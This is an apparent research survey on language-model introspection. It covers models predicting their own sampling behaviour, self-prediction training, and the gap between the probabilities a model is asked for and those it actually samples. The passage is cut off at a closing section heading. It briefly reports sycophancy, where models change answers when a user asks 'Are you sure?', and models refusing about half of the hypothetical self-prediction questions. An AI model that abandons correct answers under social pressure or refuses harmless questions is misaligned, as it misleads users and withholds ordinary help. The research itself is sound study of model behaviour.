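With $p = 0.7$, the split is 70/30 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$, the formula squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which gives 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16. At $T = 2$, it takes their square roots, which gives about 60/40. A forecast of 70% would therefore be off by about 14 points at $T = 0.5$ and 10 points at $T = 2$, even though it is correct at $T = 1$.

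Whether a model can work out its sampling temperature has been a test case for introspection since Comşa and Shanahan raised the question in 2025. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, they first asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They got better results when they had it write a sentence about elephants and then judge the temperature from it. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and concluded that its temperature was high.

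Comşa and Shanahan chose these examples to illustrate their causal definition of introspection, and they say the judgements were not always right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses a stricter criterion, which excludes anything a model could infer by reading its own output.

Song and colleagues tested 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2 and found that models judged their own temperature by the style requested in the prompt. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants. When models' judgements of their own temperature were compared with judgements by other models, self-judgement had no advantage. That comparison used only sentences from low settings (0.5 or less) and high ones (1.5 or more), so the task was easier than telling all 21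 settings apart.

A single sentence gives little evidence about temperature, though a longer text might allow a better guess. A model that has to forecast its answer before writing anything has no text to judge from, so it can only assume a common temperature such as 1 unless it is told the real one. Given the temperature, a model could apply the formula above to a one-token answer. There is no such formula for an answer that follows a chain of reasoning, because the temperature affects every token in the chain. Lowering it favours the most likely wording at each step, which could make the more common answer more or less frequent depending on where that wording leads.

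## Training a model to predict itself

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at describing its own behaviour, so it may forecast that behaviour poorly even when it has the necessary information. Researchers can test this by training a model on records of what it did and checking whether its forecasts improve on new prompts. Most of this work follows the design of Binder and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since surpassed.

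### The 2024 experiments

Binder and colleagues first ran each model on short prompts at temperature zero and recorded simple properties of its replies, such as the second character, the first word, or whether a number was even. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 30,000 examples. Each example paired a hypothetical question ("Suppose you were asked...") with the recorded property as the correct answer. The tests used the same properties but took prompts from different datasets. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of the next country in a list might be tested on the second character of the next animal.

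Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain may have come from learning to answer instead of refusing, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong prediction.

They then trained other models on the same records to see whether an outsider could learn to predict as well:

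| Model being predicted | Accuracy of self-prediction | Outside predictor | Accuracy of outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | GPT-4o | 36.2% |

GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself, compared with 12.8 to 16.7 points for the pairs in the table. More data didn't close those larger gaps. In a separate run with increasing amounts of data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

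Llama and GPT-4o learn from the same records, but their tasks differ. When Llama is given a request for an animal, it can begin to work out its own answer, so it only has to learn to report the second letter. GPT-4o also begins to work out an answer, but that answer is its own rather than Llama's, so it has to learn Llama's preferences from examples. Llama's advantage is what one would expect from self-simulation, and it doesn't require any general knowledge about itself.

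### Forecasts with the right spread

The most important finding by Binder and colleagues about output distributions is that the trained models' guesses varied in roughly the same proportions as their behaviour. They did so even though the training examples came from replies at temperature zero, which recorded only each model's most likely answer and not how likely it was. In the earlier example, where 70% of the animals a model names have "a" as their second letter, the training label would be "a".

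They measured this on 1,000 prompts that they had kept out of training:

1. They ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and calculated how often each property appeared, such as "a" as the second character.
2. They asked the hypothetical version 20 times at the same temperature and calculated how often the model guessed each property.
3. They sorted the properties into bins by how often they really appeared.
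4. In each bin, they compared the average real frequency with the average frequency of the matching guesses.

With $\bar p_b$ and $\bar q_b$ for these two averages in bin $b$, and $B$ bins in total, the score is the mean absolute deviation:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |\bar p_b - \bar q_b|$$

For Llama and the second character of an animal's name, the deviation fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. The match also held for the second and third most likely answers. For GPT-4o, self-prediction training also improved calibration on several other properties. For Llama, the improvement was clear for first words and second characters, but not for ethical choices or for whether its answer would be among a given set of options.

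The training didn't reward this match. A model that learned the task perfectly would always guess "a", the correct label, which would put its guesses 30 points above the real 70%. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the explanation. If the model internally computes several possible animals with different strengths and then takes the second letter, its uncertainty about the animal carries over to the letter. Longer training on the same labels might make the spread of its guesses less accurate, because it would push the model towards always guessing the most likely letter.

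Errors within a bin can cancel out, so a deviation of 8.7 doesn't mean the forecast for a typical prompt was off by 8.7 points. Suppose two prompts each produce some property 60% of the time, and the model guesses it 30% of the time for one and 90% for the other. The average guess is 60%, so the bin contributes no error, even though each forecast is off by 30 points.

The model also never outputs a frequency. A single guess indicates that the answer will probably have "a" as its second letter, but not whether the chance is 70% or 95%. Running the original prompt 20 times would have taken about as much compute as collecting 20 guesses, and would have measured the behaviour directly. The test suggests that the network has information about the spread of its answers when it processes the hypothetical question, but it doesn't show that the model can turn this information into a number.

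Forecasts of this kind do have one advantage over a stated percentage, because sampling settings affect the guesses as well as the replies. If each animal is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of replies with an "a" from 70% to about 80%, and the share of "a" guesses to about 84%. A stated forecast of 70% would not change.

### When the behaviour changes

A trained model might have memorised a description of itself, in which case its forecasts would go out of date when its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself, training it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples included no prediction tasks. On test prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the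 time.

The model's forecasts had therefore partly followed the change, although nobody had trained it to predict its new behaviour. That is hard to explain if the model was only recalling stored facts. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5. Further training can also make a model's answers less varied and so easier to guess, but the result for GPT-4o held after the researchers adjusted for this. But when they trained models on more than 1,000 of the new answers, the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves.

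### Long answers and changes of mind

The trained models succeeded mainly at predicting properties that the first few tokens of a reply determine. In earlier experiments, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether a film review would be positive. A single forward pass probably can't simulate that much text. Self-prediction training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. It improved clearly on one part of the test, predicting its own tokens (from 0.26 to 0.41), but that task closely resembles the training.

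The result was different for sycophancy, where Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common outcome. GPT-4o, trained on the same records, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. A model can thus get much better at predicting itself without using information that only it has.

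### Training on rates

In 2026, Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on newer models. They also measured whether it improved the models' forecasts of how often they behave in certain ways across many situations, which their main tests had found to be weak and generic:

| Model | Always guessing the most common answer | Single prompts, before training | Single prompts, after | Rates, before (correlation) | Rates, after (correlation) |
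|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Gemma and DeepSeek beat the simple guess by 14 and 24 points, respectively, before any training to predict themselves, so the poor results of models without such training in 2024 may no longer be typical. The training improved all four models' predictions about single prompts but hardly changed their predictions about rates.

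Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on rates. They used a large set of yes-or-no questions from Anthropic, in 151 categories that don't overlap with their nine main tests. In each training example, the model was given a few questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. In a second version, the model had to predict how far its rate was above or below that of a typical language model, with labels such as −17.

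To score the results, they used a quantity that differs a lot between models. Some questions in each category are worded so that "yes" endorses a behaviour, and others so that "no" does. If a model endorses the behaviour 80% of the time with the first wording and 55% with the second, its gap is 25 points, which reflects a habit of saying yes. These are the correlations between predicted and measured gaps in 40 categories that were not in the training data, for models trained on plain rates:

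| Model | Before training | After, compared with new behaviour | After, compared with old behaviour | Shift in the gap from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict the differences between categories much better, and they stated their predictions as numbers. This is better evidence that a model can learn to report rates than anything in the 2024 experiments. It isn't evidence of privileged access, because an outside model trained on the same records might also have learned which kinds of question make Llama say yes too often.

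### Why the behaviour needs measuring again

The last column of the table shows a problem with this kind of training. A model uses the same weights to make forecasts and to answer ordinary questions, so training it to forecast can also change its answers. Suppose a model answers a coin-flip prompt with "heads" in 94% of runs, and researchers train it to report 94%. If the training also lowers the real rate to 80%, the forecast still matches the original measurement but is 14 points too high. The researchers will notice only if they run the coin-flip prompt again. Training the model on the new figure could then change its behaviour again.

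Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's forecasts partly describe its behaviour before training, and they name Llama as the main case. Their correlations support this for Qwen, whose forecasts fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama changed the most, but its forecasts fit the new behaviour better. Correlations can also fail to show the problem at all. If training lowered every gap by 20 points, forecasts learned from the old records would correlate equally well with the old and new measurements, but they would all be 20 points too high.

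Researchers also need to repeat the comparison with outside predictors after training. On the test of demographic bias, rate training raised the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma better, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. That leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma's self-reports. For Llama, the corresponding figures were 0.22, 0.13 and 0.09. When Blandfort and Pawar instead gave Llama the single-prompt training from 2024, the whole improvement on this test came from Llama becoming more predictable.

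But none of the training sets consistently improved self-reports about exam accuracy or sycophancy across models. Training also didn't consistently improve forecasts made from the exact test questions, which were more accurate to begin with. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's view that a network computes its answer to a single prompt but not its rate across many situations. They suspect that training a model to predict rates only teaches it to associate certain kinds of question with certain numbers.

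### Rewarding accurate frequencies

Zeng and colleagues trained models on several self-prediction tasks, including stating how often a feature would appear in their own replies. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces forecasts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a forecast $r$ is based on their benchmark's score, $1-(r-g)^2$, where $g$ is the measured frequency, with 0.5 added if the reply has the right format.

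This reward suits the task because it favours the true frequency even when the measurements are noisy. If the feature appears with probability $p$ and the researchers measure it in $n$ independent runs, the expected squared error is

$$E\left[(r-g)^2\right] = (r-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is always $r=p$, even with a single run per prompt. This would not hold for a reward based on absolute error. With one run per prompt and a true frequency of 70%, a forecast of 100% would get the highest expected reward.

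The training data came from about 100 public datasets, and the models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Training on a mixture of tasks improved the average skill of all three on prompts from datasets they hadn't seen. That average covers nine tasks, most of which don't involve predicting the frequency of a feature, so it doesn't show how much the frequency forecasts improved. Training models to imitate correct answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, did not carry over reliably from one type of question to another.

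For most tasks, Zeng and colleagues measured the model's behaviour once, before training, and kept those labels throughout. To check this, they periodically measured the behaviour again during training and found no significant difference in the results. Their training probably changed the models only slightly. For the final evaluation, they took new measurements of the trained models. Blandfort and Pawar measured a shift in Llama's answers, so other researchers can't assume without checking that their own training will have as little effect.

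### Comparisons with outside predictors

Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict how likely an edit to a prompt was to change another model's answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although an advantage for self-prediction appeared when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

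In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no self-advantage in a similar task. They trained models to judge claims that an edit would substantially change how often some behaviour occurs. One claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would affect how often the model misstated the function's range. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the measured rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

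Training substantially improved the judgements of both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B. On new claims, they separated true from false about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversation. Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models also had to answer only yes or no, so they could recognise a large change in a rate without knowing the rate before or after it.

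Models have no consistent advantage over other models in predicting whether their own answers will be correct, according to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025). Its tests include two models with the same number of layers and the same layer size, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, so a difference in how well the training works on each model is unlikely to explain the result.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports the opposite for descriptions of internal features, the patterns of activity a network uses to represent concepts. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71–89% of its final scores at describing its own features. Qwen3 8B, trained to describe Llama's features, reached 24–66% of its own final scores. Self-prediction may have an advantage mainly when the target is something the network computes as it reads the prompt, such as a feature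 or the first word of a reply. To predict the effect of an edit, a model has to compare its behaviour on two prompts, and whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model.

Training models to describe their whole answer distribution in writing has been harder. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Xu and others sampled many answers from a model, had GPT-4 summarise them, and trained the model to write such summaries itself. Xu and others evaluated the method with a language model's ratings, which Kirchhof and colleagues found too crude to detect whether a summary gets the details of the distribution right. In Kirchhof and colleagues' own tests, explicit fine-tuning did not enable models to reveal their answer distributions.

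Other researchers train a model's behaviour to match a stated distribution, instead of training its forecast to match its behaviour. Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues used fine-tuning, which sometimes made the models worse at arithmetic.

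## The gap between the probabilities a model intends and those it carries out

A model may not output "heads" 70% of the time even when it has correctly identified 70% as the target. To test this, researchers ask for "heads" 10% of the time, then 20%, and so on, and run each prompt many times. They plot how often the model outputs "heads" against the requested percentage, which gives the model's response curve. If the model followed its instructions exactly, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The execution gap is the curve's vertical distance from that line.

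Any measurement of the distribution a model carries out needs a separate request for each choice. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang test 11 models on 15 distributions, treating separate requests and long lists written in one reply as two different tasks.

### A step instead of a diagonal

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to reply "1" with a target probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each target. At a target of 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "1" in only 2% of calls. It almost never wrote "1" at targets just below 50% and almost always did at targets just above. They found the same jump in seven other models, which they tested at targets between 45% and 55%.

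A perfect step and the diagonal enclose two triangles, each with an area of 1/8, so a model with this curve has an average execution gap of 25 percentage points if the targets are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The gap is largest just above and below 50%, where changing the instruction by one or two points completely reverses the model's behaviour.

The step even overrides strong preferences for particular words. When the target was 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" about 98% of the time. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the target for the first-listed word to 49%, Gemini never chose that word in any of the 11 pairs they tested, including "sun" and "moon".

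Models pick the most likely option less consistently when there are three options than when there are two. In one test, the targets were 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2". A model that always picks the most likely option would write "0" every time, but the five models tested wrote it at rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster tested newer models with tighter controls. Each prompt offers two letters, such as J and F, and tells the model to choose one of them with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. There were nine targets, from 1% to 99%. Foster wrote 12 versions of the prompt for each target, using three pairs of letters and varying both which letter had the stated probability and which came first. Three open models answered 480 times per target, and three commercial ones 120 times. These are the results when the models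 reasoned before answering:

| Model | Times it chose the less likely letter (unequal targets) | Share for the named letter at a 50% target, listed first | Same, listed second | Mean error over nine targets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 of 3,840 | 75% | 78% | 18.37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 3,840 | 45% | 95% | 17.63 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 46 of 3,840 | 84% | 95% | 18.74 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 960 | 67% | 58% | 16.80 |
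| GPT-6 Luna | 6 of 960 | 77% | 92% | 18.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 960 | 35% | 67% | 15.50 |

Mean errors of 15 to 19 points are what these targets produce when a model always picks the likelier letter. Such a model is off by 1 point at a target of 1%, 10 points at 10%, 25 at 25% and 33 at one third, and by the same amounts at the four targets above 50%. Averaged over all nine targets, these errors come to 15.4 points before counting any error at 50%. The six models therefore differ almost entirely in what they do at 50%. A model that followed every target exactly would still have a mean error of about 2.5 points by chance with 120 runs per target, or 1.3 with 480.

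Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest error only because two biases cancel out. At a target of 50%, it chose the named letter in 51% of replies overall, but in 35% when that letter came first and 67% when it came second, so it favoured the second letter in both cases. The last two percentages come from 60 replies each, and their Wilson intervals (24% to 48% and 54% to 77%) both exclude 50%. An agent making a decision sees only one version of the prompt, so its odds would be about two to one in favour of the second letter rather than even.

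Reasoning made some models' choices less varied. When Qwen3.8 had to answer immediately, its mean error was 9.1 points, half its error with reasoning. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times without reasoning and 46 times with it. But more varied choices were not always more accurate. Without reasoning, Nemotron picked the named letter in 56% of replies even when the instruction gave that letter a probability of 1%.

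### Why temperature changes so little

Yang and Zhang first suspected that the sampler was concentrating the probabilities too much, so they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature from 1 to the maximum of 2, but the response curve remained a step.

Jang and colleagues provide numbers that help explain this, though for a different model, GPT-4o. If a model answers with a single token, and the logits of its two options differ by $g$, the softmax formula gives these odds in favour of the likelier option:

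$$\frac{P_T(A)}{P_T(B)} = e^{g/T}$$

When GPT-4o had to choose between A and B with no instruction about probabilities, it favoured A by 6.5 in log probability, or odds of about 665 to 1. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, B became even less likely, and the difference grew to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1.

Turning this into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, because $14.75/T$ must equal $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, where the odds are still about 1,600 to 1. A temperature of 17 would also make unrelated tokens far more likely, so the model would seldom write either letter. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tried temperatures up to 10 on tasks such as picking a random digit. The outputs still failed statistical tests against the target distribution, and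 models increasingly failed to give a number in the required format.

This calculation does not apply directly to a model that reasons before answering, like Gemini 2.5 Pro. A higher temperature will vary its answers only if different chains of reasoning lead to different choices.

### Describing and sampling

GPT-4o understands the instruction but doesn't answer with the requested probabilities. When Jang and colleagues swapped the targets to 30% for A and 70% for B, its answer changed from A every time to B every time. When they asked for 1 and 5 half the time each, and never 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 in all 200 calls, which followed the exclusion but not the even split.

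They then tried ten ways of asking for five different distributions, including a fair coin and an uneven choice among five numbers. Eight of the prompts asked for one choice per call, some with instructions to reason step by step or with 20 examples in the correct proportions. For each of these eight, the average total variation distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. Of the other two prompts, one asked the model to list 20 outcomes and the other asked it to state the probabilities. Both had an average distance of 0.03.

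Writing out a list is easier for a model than making a random choice. GPT-4o's lists of 20 items came out in almost the same order every time, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between lists, so the model was filling each list in the right proportions rather than making 20 separate random choices. When the prompt asked for a list of one item, the errors were as large as with ordinary single choices.

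The model could also be copying its stated probabilities from the prompt, which contains the right numbers. But Jang and colleagues found a similar difference when the prompt did not contain them. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from US opinion surveys in the role of 100 people of different ages, incomes and political leanings, with one call per person. The distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46. When they asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public had answered, the distance was 0.22. GPT-4o was estimating other people's answers rather than its own, but the result shows that a model can have useful knowledge of a distribution that it fails to reproduce through single answers.

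Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call this failure probabilistic miscalibration. They distinguish it from the more familiar problem of overconfidence in a false claim, and a model can have either problem without the other.

The size of the gap varies between models. Jang and colleagues tested five other models from different companies, and all five wrote accurate lists. On single choices, their distance from the target exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said 47 in all 200 calls, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, the most common of which made up 11% of its answers. On the 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer in 77% of calls, a small gap, and a curve drawn from such results would not look like a step. However, GPT-5.4 is not reliable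 either, since it missed the 50/50 target for a fair coin by about 20 points.

### What post-training does to the odds

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. Several results suggest that this second stage, called post-training, widens the execution gap.

Gu and colleagues asked models to pick a random digit from 0 to 9, turned off reasoning, and read the probabilities of the first token directly. The base version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave every digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. The version trained to reason gave 3 a probability of 69% and 7 a probability of 15%. The total variation distance from a uniform choice is about 0.11 for the base version and 0.65 for the reasoning version.

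Jang and colleagues found the same direction of change in three other model families, with the average distance on their five targets rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The developers of OLMo 2 published a version from each training stage, so the change can be tracked from stage to stage. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after it had learned to imitate example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

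One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models needed a different prompt, with a few worked examples, because they don't follow bare instructions reliably. Jang and colleagues therefore also kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the weight changes from post-training to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 1.25 times the change. Extra training in general doesn't seem to be responsible, since a version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code was as accurate as the ordinary base model.

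It is less clear which part of post-training matters. Yang and Zhang suspect reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer, because it rewards giving the best answer every time. That may contribute, but the gap also grew in Mistral, whose developers describe a process without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OLMo 2's largest increases came before its final stage. The base models also sampled poorly, all missing both five-way targets by more than 0.20. Post-training did not always widen the gap. The instruction-tuned Llama came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, closer than its base version, although it was off by 0.41 on a fair coin.

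### When the model works out the odds itself

In the experiments above, the prompt states the probabilities, but an agent will more often have to derive them from a problem. Yang and Zhang tested this with an example from genetics. Biologists measure how active a gene is by counting short fragments of genetic material that match it. Some fragments match two similar genes equally well. In the prompt, 1,000 fragments match only gene A and 1,500 match only gene B. The model has to assign one ambiguous fragment so that the final totals reflect the true activity of both genes.

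If many such fragments are assigned one by one, about 40% should go to A. All five models worked this out in their reasoning but then chose A in almost none of the 100 runs. When the counts were changed so that A should receive more than half of the fragments, its share rose to nearly 100%. Across a whole dataset, always choosing the more probable gene would assign every ambiguous fragment to the gene that already had more matches.

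Gu and colleagues calculated what such a bias could cost in a security setting. A model guards four servers and can inspect one per request, while an attacker who has watched its past behaviour chooses which one to attack. The prompt says to select each server with equal probability so that the attacker can't exploit the choices. If $p_i$ is the probability of inspecting server $i$, the attacker should pick the server with the lowest probability, and will succeed with probability

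$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

The attacker's success rate is 75% if the model inspects all four servers equally often, and no other policy makes it lower. In 1,024 separate calls to each model, the rate was 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last two each inspected their least-guarded server about once in all 1,024 calls. The attacker is hypothetical and would have to observe inspections to find the weak server, but a few dozen observations would probably be enough to notice one that is almost never inspected.

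Models do not always decide to randomise when they should. Yang and Zhang also described a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product while a large rival tries to match its choice. The best strategy is to randomise, but the models mostly tried to outguess the rival. In the reply that Yang and Zhang print, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts that the rival will choose the affordable product, so it picks the luxury one. It never concluded that it should randomise, so it failed to find the right strategy rather than failing to carry it out.

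### A mechanism for a different failure

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, come closest to addressing what happens inside the network when a model fails to mix, but the mechanism they found concerns another problem. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both defect every time, so neither needs to randomize.

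In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens showed a preference for defecting through the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95%, before the final layer lowered it to 39%. The researchers also found a direction in the network's activity that controls the choice. By setting its value at one layer, they could move the probability of cooperating from 0% to about 93%.

Applying the same direction had no reliable effect in matching pennies, a game in which the equilibrium is to play heads and tails equally often. The cooperative swing was also stronger in the base model, whereas results from Gu and colleagues and Jang and colleagues suggest that much of the failure to mix comes from post-training. This circuit is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the failure to mix.

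Lekeas and Stamatopoulos randomly generated 12 games whose only equilibrium is a mixed strategy, and none of the four models they tested came close to that equilibrium in any game. In matching pennies, the larger models got close to a 50/50 split over 50 rounds, but they did so by alternating, which requires a record of earlier rounds.

### Whether "intended" is the right word

A model that calculates 40% for gene A and then answers "B" may have tried to choose at random with those odds and failed, or it may have used the odds to decide which answer was better. In the second case, its final intention was to answer "B" with certainty, and it did. The intended distribution, in the sense used so far, still differs from the executed one, but because of a decision rather than a faulty attempt at randomness.

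The best evidence for a deliberate choice comes from 68 replies that Foster read from four models. The models were playing a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, and the prompt didn't mention randomising. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then gave reasons for choosing a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose the action with the big prize.

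That isn't irrational in a game played once. With a base prize of \$100, the player in one of Foster's games earns \$400 for matching on the top row, \$200 for matching on the bottom row and \$100 otherwise. In equilibrium the opponent plays "left", which matches "top", a quarter of the time. The two actions are then worth

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 400 + \tfrac34 \cdot 100 = 175 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac14 \cdot 100 + \tfrac34 \cdot 200 = 175$$

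dollars, so a player facing such an opponent loses nothing by always choosing "top". Randomising matters only if the opponent can predict the choice. The gene problem can also be read as a request for the best single answer. If 60% of ambiguous fragments really come from gene B, always answering "B" assigns 60% of them correctly, while mixing in the right proportions assigns only $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 52\%$ correctly. Mixing gives better totals but more mistakes on individual fragments, and a model that sees only one fragment may care about getting that one right.

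This explanation fits the task with stated probabilities less well. That task has no prizes and no opponent, so neither letter is better, and the instruction asks for a random choice. The 68 replies do not cover this task, but Foster searched the models' reasoning on it for certain phrases and found an imagined random draw, such as a die landing on a number, in 82% of Nemotron's replies, 65% of Gemma's, 36% of Gemini's, 8% of Haiku's and none of Luna's. A model that imagines a draw seems at least to be imitating a random choice.

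Models also behaved differently in the two settings when Foster offered them a source of random numbers. In the task with stated probabilities, all six requested a number in more than 99% of decisions. In the game, Gemma requested one in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. The same model may therefore try to randomise when told to, but choose not to when one action appears preferable. However, the offer itself could have suggested randomising, so these results don't prove what the models were trying to do without it.

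A sincere attempt to mix could also produce a step. Suppose a model imagines a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and answers "1" whenever $u$ is below the target $p$. Its response curve is then

$$r(p) = P(u < p)$$

which is the diagonal only if the imagined numbers are spread evenly. If they all lie close to 0.42, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a target of about 42%. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to follow this procedure for the 70/30 target, and the numbers it wrote down ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. None reached 0.7, so the answer was A every time. But such numbers don't always determine the answer. For an uneven choice among five options, GPT-4o's answer agreed with its own number in only 20% of replies.

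If models relied on a biased imagined number, the jump would occur near the numbers they imagine most often, which would vary between models. In Yang and Zhang's experiment, it occurred at 50% for all eight models. A model whose imagined numbers clustered around 0.42 would write "1" almost every time at a target of 45%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2% of calls. The models therefore seem more likely to be comparing the two probabilities and picking the larger one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could also settle on an answer first and then imagine a number that fits it.

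Researchers could test this by editing the reasoning. If a model writes "the random number is 0.42, so I choose A", they could change 0.42 to 0.83 and let it continue. Switching to B would show that the imagined draw determines the choice, while staying at A would show that it doesn't. They could also explain the purpose of randomising by telling the model that 1,000 copies will receive the same prompt and only the totals will count. If the model had been giving its best single answer on purpose, its curve should move toward the diagonal, or its reasoning should at least stop favouring one option. If it was already trying to randomise, the new information should change little. The server prompt partly does this by explaining why the choices must be unpredictable, and the models still failed.

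Neither description fits models that answer immediately. GPT-4o's odds of 2.5 million to 1 come from a single token, with no written reasoning where it could have weighed the options or imagined a draw. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model treats the instruction as identifying one correct answer. If so, post-training may have taught it to turn "A is more likely" into "the answer is A" without anything resembling a decision.

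Asking the model to predict its own choices would give further evidence of what it intends. A model that has worked out a 40% probability for gene A and intends to answer "B" should predict that it will choose A in about 0% of runs. A model that is trying to choose A in 40% of runs should predict 40%, unless it can predict that it will almost always choose B instead. A prediction of 0% would therefore be harder to interpret than one of 40%, because it could come from either kind of model.

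## Whether models recognise that their random choices are biased

Reasoning models often comment on their own randomness while they choose. Gu and colleagues published summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning as it picked digits from 0 to 9. In one, the model wrote that it would use its "internal pseudo-random number generator", and it answered 7. In another, it described such a generator spinning, answered 2 and concluded that every digit had been equally likely. Both descriptions are wrong, because the network contains no such generator and the only random draw happens in the sampler. Two examples can't establish how often models notice that their choices are biased.

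### Breaking a tie between two activities

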